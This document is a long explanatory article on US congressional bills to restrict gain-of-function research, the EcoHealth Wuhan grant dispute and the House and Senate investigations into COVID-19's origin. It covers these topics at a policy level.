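# Congress, gain-of-function research and the dispute over COVID-19's origin

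## Gain-of-function research and how it was overseen before the bills

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In American politics the phrase usually refers only to experiments that may make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The federal government funds some of this work, chiefly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Since 2021 members of Congress, mostly Republicans, have introduced bills to restrict or end that funding. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has led the effort in the Senate.

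The bills came after COVID-19, and the debate over them has become tied up with the dispute over how the pandemic began. The lab-leak hypothesis is that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, whether or not anyone had altered it there. The natural spillover hypothesis is that it passed to people from animals outside any laboratory. Scientists and officials had disagreed about gain-of-function experiments, and about what to call them, for years before the pandemic.

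### What counts as gain of function

To a geneticist, any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability is a gain of function, and such mutations often arise in nature. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, starts from this definition. The Service warns that a funding ban that used it could disrupt work in fields such as bioenergy that nobody in the debate is worried about. Wolinetz (2024), a former director of NIH's Office of Science Policy, told a Senate committee in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* that virologists disliked the phrase from the outset because they thought it too broad a label for a handful of influenza studies.

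Federal policy settled on a much narrower category of research. The Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) review process, which the government set up in 2017, does not use the term "gain of function". *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, sets out the definition it uses instead. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is probably both highly transmissible, to the point of uncontrollable spread among people, and highly virulent in people. An enhanced one results from work that increases a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens recovered from nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are, and the policy also excludes surveillance and the routine work of making vaccines.

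Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) defined gain-of-function research more broadly, as research that adds, removes or enhances a trait in a microorganism in a way that could raise the risk of illness or death in humans. That definition covered a project to protect African wildlife from Ebola with a vaccine that spreads from animal to animal, even though the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach people. Whether an experiment counts as gain-of-function research therefore depends a good deal on whose definition is used.

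### From the bird flu papers to the funding pause

The phrase "gain-of-function" entered politics in 2011 with two NIH-funded studies, one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and one at Erasmus University in the Netherlands. Both produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans when studying respiratory disease. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended that the journals not publish the papers. The board had never made such a recommendation before. It later reversed itself, and the papers appeared in 2012.

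At that stage the dispute was mostly about publication. Senator Joe Lieberman, who then chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, feared that the papers would give someone a blueprint for a weapon. According to Wolinetz, accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 shifted attention to whether anyone should do such experiments at all. In two lapses unrelated to gain-of-function research, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory that June, believing they were dead, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found vials of viable smallpox virus in a cold room in July.

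In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. NIH found 21 projects with such experiments. The pause exempted work that met an urgent public health need, including early studies to develop animal models of MERS, which researchers need to test treatments.

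The pause lasted three years while the government sought advice. The advisory board held six public meetings, the National Academies held two symposia, and a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a risk-benefit analysis of about 1,100 pages. According to Wolinetz, most of those who weighed in wanted to balance a necessary benefit against a serious risk, while a small, passionate group saw little or no value in the work and wanted to end public funding or ban it by law. Another vocal minority, she said, saw no need for new oversight. Wolinetz had helped run the system being criticized, and her account of each camp's size is an impression, since nobody took a poll. But the camps clearly existed before COVID-19. In February 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby complained in the *Washington Post* that the government was approving dangerous experiments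 in secret. Early in 2020 officials asked the advisory board to look at transparency again, but the pandemic cut that review short.

### Who decided what P3CO reviewed

HHS adopted P3CO in December 2017 and lifted the pause the same day. The policy put an extra review on top of the ordinary grant process, and a proposal had to get through several hands to reach it:

1. Peer reviewers judged the proposal's scientific merit.
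2. If NIH was considering it for money, a program officer checked whether it involved a potential pandemic pathogen. In practice this happened at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that pays for most such research.
3. A committee of NIAID staff decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen.
4. If so, the proposal went to a review group of HHS officials, who applied eight criteria. One asked whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well.
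5. The group made a recommendation. NIH was free to reject it, but had to report its decision to the group and the White House science office.

The group could review only what the funding agency chose to send it. The policy also did not specify how likely an outcome had to be to count as "reasonably" anticipated. One expert told GAO that some readers might take this to mean more likely than not, and others certain. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but officials at HHS and the CDC acknowledged that more clarity would help. NIAID had instructed its staff in its own written guidance to err on the side of inclusion.

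Only four projects reached the group during the life of the policy, according to *Research Reviews*, the record kept by ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the reviews. Two were studies of bird flu transmission that the 2014 pause had interrupted. The group approved both with changes in 2018, after finding no safer way to answer the same questions, and NIAID released the money in 2019. The third, referred in 2019, went ahead only without its enhanced-pathogen work. NIAID referred the fourth in 2024 and funded no part of it.

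The four referrals could mean that very few scientists propose such experiments, or that the agency funding them read the definition narrowly. GAO could not determine which, and concluded that HHS had no assurance it was seeing every proposal it should. No other department set up a similar review, and HHS's review did not cover privately funded work.

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy meant to fix some of these problems. It merged P3CO with the separate rules on dual use research of concern, meaning life sciences research whose results could be misused to do serious harm. It also broadened the criteria for oversight. A pathogen now had only to be likely to spread uncontrollably and to cause "moderate to severe" disease, whatever organism the research started with, and experiments that helped it evade existing immunity counted as enhancement. The policy was due to take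 effect in May 2025, the same month that President Trump's Executive Order 14292 called for it to be revised or replaced.

### Benefits, risks and what HHS keeps to itself

Supporters of the research point out that viruses mutate whether or not anyone studies them. If scientists know which changes would let a bird flu virus spread among mammals, surveillance teams can look for those changes in the field, and health agencies can decide which vaccines to prepare and stockpile. The experiments can also show which parts of a virus make good drug targets and how resistance might arise. Some defenders add that safer methods can suggest what a natural virus might become but cannot prove it. Wolinetz told the senators that declining to do the research also carries a risk.

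Opponents answer that an accident with an enhanced pathogen would spread beyond the laboratory and even the country, endangering people who never agreed to the risk. They also worry that terrorists could use published methods as readily as other scientists could. They question what the experiments have produced, since a mutation found in the laboratory may never appear in nature, and manufacturers generally develop vaccines against threats that already have. Research on weakened strains or computer models, they argue, could yield much of the same knowledge at less risk.

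The most recent official attempt to assess what the research has produced is a January 2026 GAO report, which five House Republicans requested. GAO reviewed 11 publications and a set of policy reports, nearly all from 2019 to 2024, and interviewed eight experts. Seven of the eight said the research had advanced the understanding of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. Four said it had helped lead to vaccines or treatments, including for COVID-19, and four disagreed. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a result. Those who see a benefit count findings that contribute to a vaccine years later, while some skeptics count only experiments that developers used directly.

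Seven of the eight also said that the research can pose safety and security risks. None of the publications identified an illness or outbreak that definitively came from it, although one expert blamed it for COVID-19. This is weak evidence for a conclusion either way, because seven of the 11 publications were commentaries and GAO did not choose its experts as a representative sample. The Congressional Research Service also points out that no single body collects reports of laboratory incidents in the United States, which makes the lack of identified cases hard to interpret.

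GAO was firmer in criticizing how little HHS discloses. HHS publishes a general account of the four P3CO projects, but it does not regularly publish the results of its other risk reviews, the precautions it required, or the number of higher-risk projects it supports. It already has much of this information. In December 2024 its agencies sent the White House a report on their dual use research of concern, listing the risks and safeguards for each project. NIH officials told GAO that the agency had supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual use list, most of which would not have met the P3CO definition. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because no rule required it. CDC and ASPR officials favored releasing more. HHS neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendation to do so.

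The earlier audit had found that HHS would not name the members of the P3CO review group either. Officials cited threats against staff whom people associated with gain-of-function research.

### The EcoHealth grant and the quarrel of 2021

The grant at the center of the later hearings never reached that group. On May 27, 2014, NIH awarded it to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies how diseases pass from wildlife to people, for a project called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence." The grant totaled $3.75 million through fiscal year 2020. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a subaward; a news brief, *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*, puts the institute's share at $600,000. The work combined surveillance of coronaviruses in bats with laboratory experiments, some of which joined parts of different coronaviruses into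 hybrids, or chimeras.

NIAID twice considered whether its own restrictions applied, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). In May 2016, after reading a progress report, staff told EcoHealth that the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if any grew much faster than expected. In July NIAID accepted that the pause did not apply and wrote a stopping rule into the grant. In July 2018, after P3CO had replaced the pause, NIAID reviewed the experiments again and found that the policy did not cover them.

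NIH gave GAO two reasons: nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect humans, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens, and nobody expected the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. Critics point out that the hybrids could infect human cells in the laboratory. Defenders reply that the original virus could already do that, so the experiment had not enhanced it.

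The grant's terms for its fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIAID at once if a virus grew more than ten times as much as its natural counterpart. The report for that year was due in September 2019. EcoHealth submitted it in August 2021, and NIH had not asked for it in the nearly two years since it was due. NIH then concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the growth limit. EcoHealth disputed the finding and said it had in any case reported the experiment a year earlier. NIH does not believe that the work was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19. The Inspector General took no position on the science, but faulted both NIH's and EcoHealth's monitoring and asked NIH to assess whether NIAID staff were erring on the side of inclusion. NIH had already terminated the grant in April 2020 without a valid reason or notice of the right to appeal, then reinstated and suspended it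 that July.

Paul raised the grant at Senate hearings in May and July 2021, charging that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, denied it and said in July that qualified staff had judged the work not to be gain-of-function research. Paul accused him of lying to Congress. Their dispute was still going on in August 2026, when Paul's committee voted to hold Fauci in contempt for invoking his right to silence (Etzel, 2026, *Fauci held in contempt by Rand Paul's committee*).

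Paul used "gain-of-function" roughly as a biologist or a newspaper reader might, to mean that scientists had assembled new viruses that could infect human cells. Fauci used it as shorthand for the federal test, which the work met only if reviewers expected in advance that it would make an already dangerous pathogen worse for people. Both men could therefore have made their statements without lying. But their different definitions do not show that NIAID applied the test correctly, and the test left that judgment to the institute, which was paying for the work.

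## The Risky Research Review Act and the moratorium bills

Paul's main bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would take that judgment away from the agencies that fund the research. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, and no federal agency could fund high-risk experiments on dangerous pathogens unless a majority of the board agreed. The bill would not ban any experiment outright, and companies or foundations spending their own money would not need the board's approval. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, another Republican, has pressed for a blunter measure that would cut off federal grants to any institution doing gain-of-function research.

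### Two committee votes

Paul introduced the first version, S. 4667, on July 10, 2024, without a cosponsor. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, then chaired the homeland security committee, and Paul was its senior Republican. The two negotiated a new text, and the committee approved it 8–1 on September 25, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges bulletin *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

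Paul and Peters introduced the Risky Research Review Act as S. 854 on March 5, 2025, and Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 1864, in the House the same day. The committee, which Paul chaired by then, approved S. 854 by 11 votes to 2 on July 30. AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* names the two opponents as Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Andy Kim of New Jersey, both Democrats. The reported version of the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) records that Paul sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment on September 17, and it went onto the calendar of bills ready for a floor vote.

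The bill's place on the calendar does not guarantee a vote, and in August 2026 Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed it as waiting for floor action. H.R. 1864 went to two House committees, and neither had acted on it by January 2026.

Both bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Before then, the Act would have to pass both chambers, alone or as part of a larger bill, to become law. Otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and the committee votes will not carry over. Paul would also need a new Democratic partner, because Peters did not run for re-election in 2026 and his term also ends on January 3.

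### What changed after July 2024

The Senate's original *Risky Research Review Act* (2024) was much broader than the current bill. Its definition of high-risk research covered any life sciences research that "could pose a threat to public health, safety, or national security", all research on potential pandemic pathogens, and the collection or surveillance of those pathogens. The board could also have vetoed life sciences grants that were not high-risk, and the bill's list of life sciences included marine biology and health robotics.

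Later in 2024 Paul drafted a replacement text, also titled the *Risky Research Review Act*. It replaced the general "threat" test and the reference to surveillance with narrower definitions. It also gave a board seat to a biosafety expert, correcting an error in the first version, which provided for nine members but described only eight. The new text limited Senate confirmation to the board's executive director.

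The penalties in S. 854 are milder too. Under the July 2024 version, an agency employee who broke the certification rules would have faced a penalty of at least $10,000 and the loss of a federal pension, whether or not the breach was deliberate. An inspector general could have permanently barred an institution from federal funding for a false statement. S. 854 would punish only knowing violations. The employee would face ordinary civil service discipline and permanently lose any security clearance, while the institution would be subject to the government's existing process for suspending or excluding recipients of federal money.

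### How the board would work

Under the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), the president would appoint eight people from outside government to a nine-member board: five life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. The ninth member, a full-time executive director, would also be a life scientist. None could have worked for the federal government in the previous three years. No more than four at a time could have present or past ties to a group of agencies that includes NIAID and the Defense Department. Members would have to disclose any involvement in high-risk research, which would count as a potential conflict of interest and could lead to their recusal or removal.

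The bill would require the board's approval for gain-of-function research and for dual use research of concern that involves a high-consequence pathogen. It defines gain-of-function research as an experiment that "may enhance the transmissibility or virulence" of such a pathogen. It lists 13 kinds of dual use work, including experiments that could change which species a pathogen infects or help it resist treatment, and the board could add more.

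A pathogen qualifies as high-consequence if it is likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease, which is close to the test in the 2024 policy. It also qualifies if it is on a list that includes influenza A, the coronavirus groups containing the SARS and MERS viruses, smallpox, Ebola, Nipah and the plague bacterium. Seasonal flu does not count unless someone has added genetic material from another high-consequence pathogen. The board could extend this list as well.

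An institution applying for any federal life sciences grant would have to state, under penalty of perjury, whether the work was high-risk. The funding agency would then certify that the answer was valid. At least 30 days before making an award, the agency would send the board a notice containing both documents, even if it and the applicant both considered the work harmless. The board could review any award and would make the final decision on what the definitions mean.

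For high-risk research, the board would have 120 days from the notice to vote. It would weigh 11 considerations, including:

- threats to public health, to national security, and to large populations of animals and plants;
- the dangers of the material itself and of the information that the work might produce;
- whether any of the work would take place abroad;
- whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks, and whether a safer method could deliver them.

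No single factor would determine the board's decision. A majority vote would bind the agency, which could ask for a meeting but could not appeal under the bill. The board would also set minimum standards for containment, security and staff vetting. For research related to a public health emergency or a specific national security concern, an agency could request a faster review, and could fund the work temporarily if the board did not answer within 15 days.

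If a funded project that the institution had declared low-risk began to look high-risk, the institution would have 24 hours to pause it and five days to notify the agency in writing. If the agency decided that the work had become high-risk, the project would go to the board. Otherwise, the work could resume.

### A Wuhan-style proposal under both systems

Suppose a nonprofit asks NIAID to renew a grant under which a Wuhan laboratory makes hybrids of bat coronaviruses related to the SARS virus. The proposed work closely resembles the EcoHealth work that NIAID assessed in 2018.

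Under P3CO, the institute's own staff decided that the work fell outside the policy, partly because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people. The departmental review group therefore never saw the proposal.

The Act would make that reason irrelevant. Its list covers the whole subgenus of coronaviruses that includes the SARS virus, so relatives found in bats count as high-consequence pathogens whether or not they have infected a person. The applicant would still have to say whether the experiments "may enhance" transmissibility or virulence. "May" is a lower threshold than "reasonably anticipated", so applicants would find it harder to answer no about hybrids whose growth NIAID thought uncertain enough to need a reporting rule. But an applicant could still answer no in good faith, because faster growth in the laboratory does not necessarily mean greater danger to people.

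That answer would not settle the matter as it did in 2018. NIAID would have to certify it and send it to the board before releasing the money, and the board could overrule both the applicant and NIAID. Review would be automatic if the applicant answered yes, but after a no, someone would first have to spot this proposal among the notices for every other life sciences award.

The Act would give the decision to different people and require them to make it openly, but it would not dictate the result. The board would have to consider the foreign location and whether a safer method was possible, both of which could count against the proposal. It could then refuse the funding, approve the work in a more secure laboratory, or accept the applicant's case and approve the proposal unchanged.

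After the award, if the work counted as high-risk, EcoHealth would also need NIAID's consent before passing money to Wuhan, and the board could ask to see the Wuhan laboratory's annual reports. A board with that right might have asked for the overdue EcoHealth report that NIH never requested, though this would have been of little use if the report had not been written.

If EcoHealth had declared the work low-risk and a hybrid then grew far more than expected, the 24-hour rule might apply. That rule depends on the laboratory recognizing the problem and telling its American partner. NIAID would then make the next decision, and if it concluded that the work was still low-risk, the experiments could resume without going to the board. For research already under way, the Act therefore keeps a version of the arrangement that Paul objects to.

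### Breadth, delay and duplication

Even the narrowed bill would affect much ordinary biology. S. 854 defines life sciences research as the study or use of any living organism, any virus, or anything they produce. A botanist studying drought in wheat would have to make the same sworn statement as a virologist, and the agency would have to certify it and give the board 30 days' notice. An institution doing any research with a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists) would have to disclose who pays for "all active research", which, read literally, could mean every project on a university campus.

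The word "may" adds to the problem. Scientists often run an experiment because they do not know what a mutation will do, and few could swear that an altered influenza virus will not become more transmissible. The penalties apply only to knowing falsehoods, so an honest misjudgment should not be penalized, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise declaring anything doubtful.

This would send more work to a small board. It could hire up to 25 staff, and all its members except the director could keep outside jobs. NIH reported to GAO 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the existing dual use list, which gives a rough idea of the load, though many would fall outside the Act's definition of high-risk research. If half needed a vote, the board would have to decide two or three a week, plus those from other agencies, whereas P3CO's review group received only four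 in all.

A missed deadline would hurt the applicant, because an agency could not fund high-risk research until the board approved it, except under the emergency procedure. The start dates would create another delay. The ban on funding without approval would take effect 180 days after the Act became law, but the board could not approve anything until day 270. For about three months, agencies could make no new awards for high-risk research, even under the emergency procedure, which would also start on day 270. In the July 2024 version both provisions took effect at 180 days, so the gap looks like a drafting accident that an amendment could easily fix.

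The bill would also duplicate oversight, because it repeals none of the existing rules on dangerous pathogens. Agencies would have to build their own system for spotting high-risk proposals and run it alongside the board's system and any White House policy in force. Research institutions were already uneasy about the executive branch's rules. The day before the committee's 2025 vote, AAMC and 39 other organizations wrote to NIH's director with concerns about how agencies were carrying out Executive Order 14292, according to AAMC. The letter was not about the Act, but the Act would give the same institutions another system to satisfy.

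Supporters reply that a separate body is worth the trouble because agencies should not judge their own grants. Redfield and Moffit (2026) argue in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* that the final decision should move from NIH to an independent commission. Robert Redfield directed the CDC when the pandemic began. In *Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025), the Office of Senator Rand Paul describes the board as the first independent oversight body for such research and says the pandemic exposed failures that make it necessary.

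The case for the Act does not depend on the lab-leak hypothesis. GAO found that P3CO's reviewers saw only what the funder sent them. The Act addresses that weakness directly, because the board would be notified of every award and could review any of them. The objections about workload and delay are harder to answer, but they concern the bill's details more than its principle. Congress could limit the notices to grants involving listed pathogens, or give the board more staff, and still leave the decision with someone other than the funder.

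### The moratorium bills

Marshall's bill, S. 738, which he introduced with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on February 26, 2025, needs no board and has a single operative sentence. The U.S. Senate's *Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act* (2025) would bar federal research grants to any university or research institute that is conducting gain-of-function research.

The penalty falls on the whole institution, so a university with one such laboratory would also lose its federal grants for cancer research and astronomy. It would apply no matter who paid for the experiments, which would put pressure on privately funded work that Paul's Act does not cover. The bill's text goes well beyond Marshall's description of it to the Senate. He said it "does one simple thing", which is to stop federal money from funding research that could turn a virus into a weapon.

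Its definition is also broad, covering genetic alterations that "change or enhance" the biological functions of any influenza virus, including seasonal flu, any coronavirus or any select agent. A change need not make the virus more dangerous, so the definition could cover weakening a flu virus to make a vaccine. The bill has no exception for vaccines or emergencies and no waiver process. It also has no end date, although Marshall calls it a moratorium.

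| | Risky Research Review Act (S. 854) | Moratorium bill (S. 738) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The board approves or refuses each high-risk project | The institution loses all federal research grants |
| Privately funded experiments | Not covered | Cost the institution its federal grants |
| Seasonal flu | Exempt unless combined with a high-consequence pathogen | Covered |
| Emergencies | Faster review, with temporary funding possible | No exception |
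| Furthest recorded step | Senate calendar | Referred to the Senate health committee |

Marshall has repeatedly tried to pass such measures by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committee and debate but fails if a single senator objects. In August 2022, according to the Hutch Post (2022), he cited Democrats' objection to a full moratorium and asked for a narrower bill, the SAFE Risky Research Act. It would have barred federal funding for risky research with hostile countries.

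On June 4, 2024, he asked the Senate to adopt S. Res. 718, a resolution urging the government to place an immediate moratorium on all federally funded gain-of-function research. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, reserved the right to object (Congressional Record, 2024). The resolution expressed only the "sense of the Senate", so it could not have bound any agency even if adopted. An earlier bill, S. 81, would have had legal force. LegiPlex's *Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act* (2025), a legislative database entry, describes the same institution-wide ban on grants that Marshall later put into S. 738.

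In 2026 Marshall asked the Senate to take S. 738 from the health committee and pass it at once. The request is in the Congressional Record, and *Senator Marshall: Congress Must Permanently End Gain-of-Function Research*, from his office, gives the full speech. He wanted to write the Trump administration's funding halt into permanent law, at least until someone could show Congress a foolproof way to do the research safely. He also told the Senate as fact that gain-of-function research had produced the COVID-19 virus, though the virus's origin remains in dispute. Like Paul's Act, S. 738 lapses in January 2027 unless enacted first.

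Congress has found it easier to restrict research abroad. In May 2021 the Senate adopted by voice vote an amendment from Paul to bar federal funding of gain-of-function research in China, but the bill that carried it never became law. Congress did enact a related restriction in the PREVENT Pandemics Act, part of the December 2022 spending package. It stops HHS from funding research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" if the work involves pathogens of pandemic potential or certain listed agents. This restriction would probably block a new Wuhan subaward without anyone having to decide whether the work was gain-of-function research, but it would not block the same experiments in an American laboratory.

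## The House report and the Senate hearings

While Paul and Marshall pressed their bills in the Senate, the House ran the largest congressional investigation of the pandemic. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic began work in February 2023 with nine Republicans and seven Democrats. Brad Wenstrup, an Ohio Republican, chaired it, and Raul Ruiz of California led the Democrats. The first item in its mandate was the origin of the virus, including federal funding of gain-of-function research. The mandate also covered school closures, vaccines and fraud in relief programs.

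By December 2024, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic had conducted more than 30 interviews and depositions and reviewed over a million pages of documents, according to its press release, *FINAL REPORT* (2024). In the subcommittee's 520-page report, *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), the Republican majority found that the virus "likely" emerged from a laboratory or research accident. The subcommittee went further in the press release, announcing that it had "confirmed the most likely origin of the pandemic."

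The case for a leak takes up fewer than five of those pages and relies heavily on opinion. The majority quoted Redfield, the former CDC director; John Ratcliffe, a former director of national intelligence; and Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister. It covered the main scientific studies favoring natural spillover in a single paragraph, which listed critical remarks about them without explaining their findings.

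### Five arguments for a laboratory leak

The press release gives five arguments, beginning with the claim that the virus has a biological characteristic "not found in nature." This is the furin cleavage site, a short section of the spike protein that helps the virus infect human cells. The claim is wrong as worded, because other coronaviruses have such sites, including MERS and two that cause common colds, as Edward Holmes and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 review in *Cell*. In the full report, the majority made the narrower claim that no other known member of the virus's own subgroup of coronaviruses has one. It also cited DEFUSE, a 2018 proposal in which EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute offered to add such sites to SARS-like viruses. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, rejected the proposal, and no public evidence shows that anyone did the work anyway. Even so, DEFUSE is the best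 circumstantial evidence for an engineered virus, because it described the feature that makes this virus unusual.

The majority also argued that all known cases stem from a single introduction into humans, whereas earlier pandemics involved several. But Jonathan Pekar and colleagues had concluded in *Science* in 2022 that two early branches of the virus probably came from separate jumps from animals. A later correction to their calculations weakened the statistical support for this. Even a single introduction would not point to a laboratory, since one infected animal could also have started the pandemic.

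The outbreak was first detected in Wuhan, home to China's leading laboratory for SARS-like viruses. US intelligence agencies judged in June 2023 that some of the laboratory's researchers had probably not always taken adequate precautions. Michael Worobey and colleagues, also in *Science* in 2022, instead traced the outbreak's location to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. They found that the earliest known patients lived clustered around the market, even those with no known link to it. Critics reply that the virus may have been spreading before it reached the market, and that doctors looked hardest for cases nearby. A leak would require the laboratory to have held the virus or a close ancestor, and the agencies had no indication that it did.

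The argument about sick researchers is weaker. The press release describes staff at the Wuhan institute falling ill in autumn 2019 with "a COVID-like virus." The State Department fact sheet behind this claim described symptoms consistent with both COVID-19 and ordinary seasonal illness, but the press release left out the seasonal illness. The intelligence agencies concluded in 2023 that the illnesses supported neither hypothesis.

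Finally, the majority argued that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. Investigators found infected animals after the SARS and MERS outbreaks, but nobody has found one for COVID-19, and this is still the largest gap in the case for natural spillover. Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues gave the best reply in *Cell* in 2024, reporting that swabs from the market contained genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals in the same area as traces of the virus. This shows that susceptible animals were at the market, but not that any of them was infected. The authorities closed the market on January 1, 2020, and investigators never tested the live mammals on sale there, so the proof may no longer exist.

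### Where the origin question stands

The intelligence agencies are divided, and most report "low confidence" in their views, meaning that the evidence is thin or fragmentary. As of 2023, the FBI favored a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and the Energy Department did so with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned toward natural spillover, all with low confidence, and the CIA had not taken a side. In January 2025 the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely, but that both explanations remained plausible. Ratcliffe had just become its director, but its analysts had prepared the assessment before he arrived.

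In June 2025, the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens found instead that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information it had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of biosafety in Wuhan's laboratories. China considers the matter closed. Its foreign ministry dismissed the House report as having "no credibility" and cited an earlier joint mission with the WHO that had called a leak extremely unlikely, according to Fortune (2024).

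The kind of leak matters for gain-of-function policy. A researcher could have caught an unaltered virus while collecting samples from bats, and a ban on enhancing pathogens would not have prevented that. Dillinger (2024) noted in *House COVID-19 panel releases final report criticizing public health response* that most US intelligence agencies believe nobody genetically engineered the virus. The House panel's majority nevertheless concluded that an incident involving gain-of-function research was the most likely origin. That claim goes further than saying the virus leaked from a laboratory, and the evidence for it is weaker.

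### NIH, EcoHealth and the "Proximal Origin" paper

The majority's findings on grant management were better supported. Like the HHS Inspector General, it faulted NIH's oversight of EcoHealth and EcoHealth's reporting, including the overdue fifth-year report. It also found that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan and accused Fauci of playing "semantics" with the definition. Whether those two findings are correct depends on which definition one uses.

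The Democrats agreed about EcoHealth's conduct but not about its role in the pandemic. In a May 2024 staff report, Select Subcommittee Democrats examined EcoHealth's claim that its report was late because NIH's filing system had locked it out in July 2019. An NIH forensic investigation found no sign of a lockout. On July 30 EcoHealth had emailed NIH to ask about the due date without mentioning any problem, and in September its president, Peter Daszak, told colleagues he still had to finish and send the report.

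The Democrats found no evidence that work under the grant had led to the virus, because the viruses studied under it were too distantly related. Fauci had made the same argument to the subcommittee in June 2024, saying it was "molecularly impossible" for those viruses to have become the one that causes COVID-19. The argument is a strong defense of the grant, but it does not cover any other work at the Wuhan laboratory. The Democrats acknowledged that their analysis would remain incomplete while the institute withheld its laboratory notebooks.

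Agreement between the parties led to quick action. On May 1, 2024, Republicans on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic published their own interim report and recommended cutting EcoHealth and Daszak off from federal money. HHS suspended both that month and, in January 2025, barred them from federal funding for five years.

The parties disagreed most sharply over "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2," a paper that five scientists published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020. "Proximal Origin" stated, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible." Weeks earlier, on January 31, its lead author, Kristian Andersen, had told Fauci that the virus might have been engineered. The majority concluded that Fauci had "prompted" the paper to disprove a lab leak.

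The evidence supports only part of that claim. Andersen told a journal that Fauci and others had prompted the paper, and he separately described its aim as disproving the lab-leak theory. But he testified that Fauci had suggested writing a paper if Andersen believed the virus had come from a laboratory. Another author, Robert Garry, testified that Fauci had never directed him to write one. The record shows that scientists moved very quickly from private alarm to public confidence and that officials took a close interest, but not that Fauci dictated the conclusion.

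### What the House recommended

In a separate document, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic recommended considering a pause on all high-risk pathogen research until new rules were ready. It also suggested moving final approval from the agency funding the work to an independent body, which is the central idea of Paul's Act. It went beyond the Act in one respect by raising the possibility of a single set of rules for all such research, whoever funds it.

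Other proposals responded to the EcoHealth case. Every high-risk grant would set a threshold above which researchers must report unexpected growth in a pathogen, and the funding agency would have 48 hours to pass such a report to Congress. Grantees would have 48 hours to hand over laboratory notebooks on request. The majority also wanted researchers to replace some work with live viruses with artificial intelligence.

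None of this was binding, and on the largest questions the majority asked the government only to "evaluate" a change. The subcommittee adopted the report by voice vote at a 13-minute meeting on December 4, 2024, according to the transcript (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, *Business Meeting*, 2025). Ruiz entered objections from Fauci, HHS and others into the record and noted that the two parties had written separate final reports. He still called for closing off the paths by which new viruses emerge, "be they in nature or in a lab," and said the subcommittee had done too little of that work.

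### Two Senate hearings in the summer of 2024

Meanwhile, Paul and Peters were running a joint investigation in the Senate, with separate hearings on the pandemic's origin and the oversight of research. At the origin hearing on June 18, 2024, Garry defended natural spillover, while Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist, and Steven Quay, a physician and biotechnology executive, argued for a laboratory origin. Witnesses also called for stronger oversight of risky research in general, and Peters made that the subject of the hearing on July 11, the day after Paul introduced his bill. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published the transcript of the July hearing as *Risky Research* (2025).

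Of the four witnesses on July 11, Redfield agreed most with Paul. He believed that a research experiment and a leak had caused the pandemic, supported the bill, and wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function research until the country had debated its value. He had once thought such work might give scientists a head start on vaccines, but changed his mind because vaccine development had become so fast.

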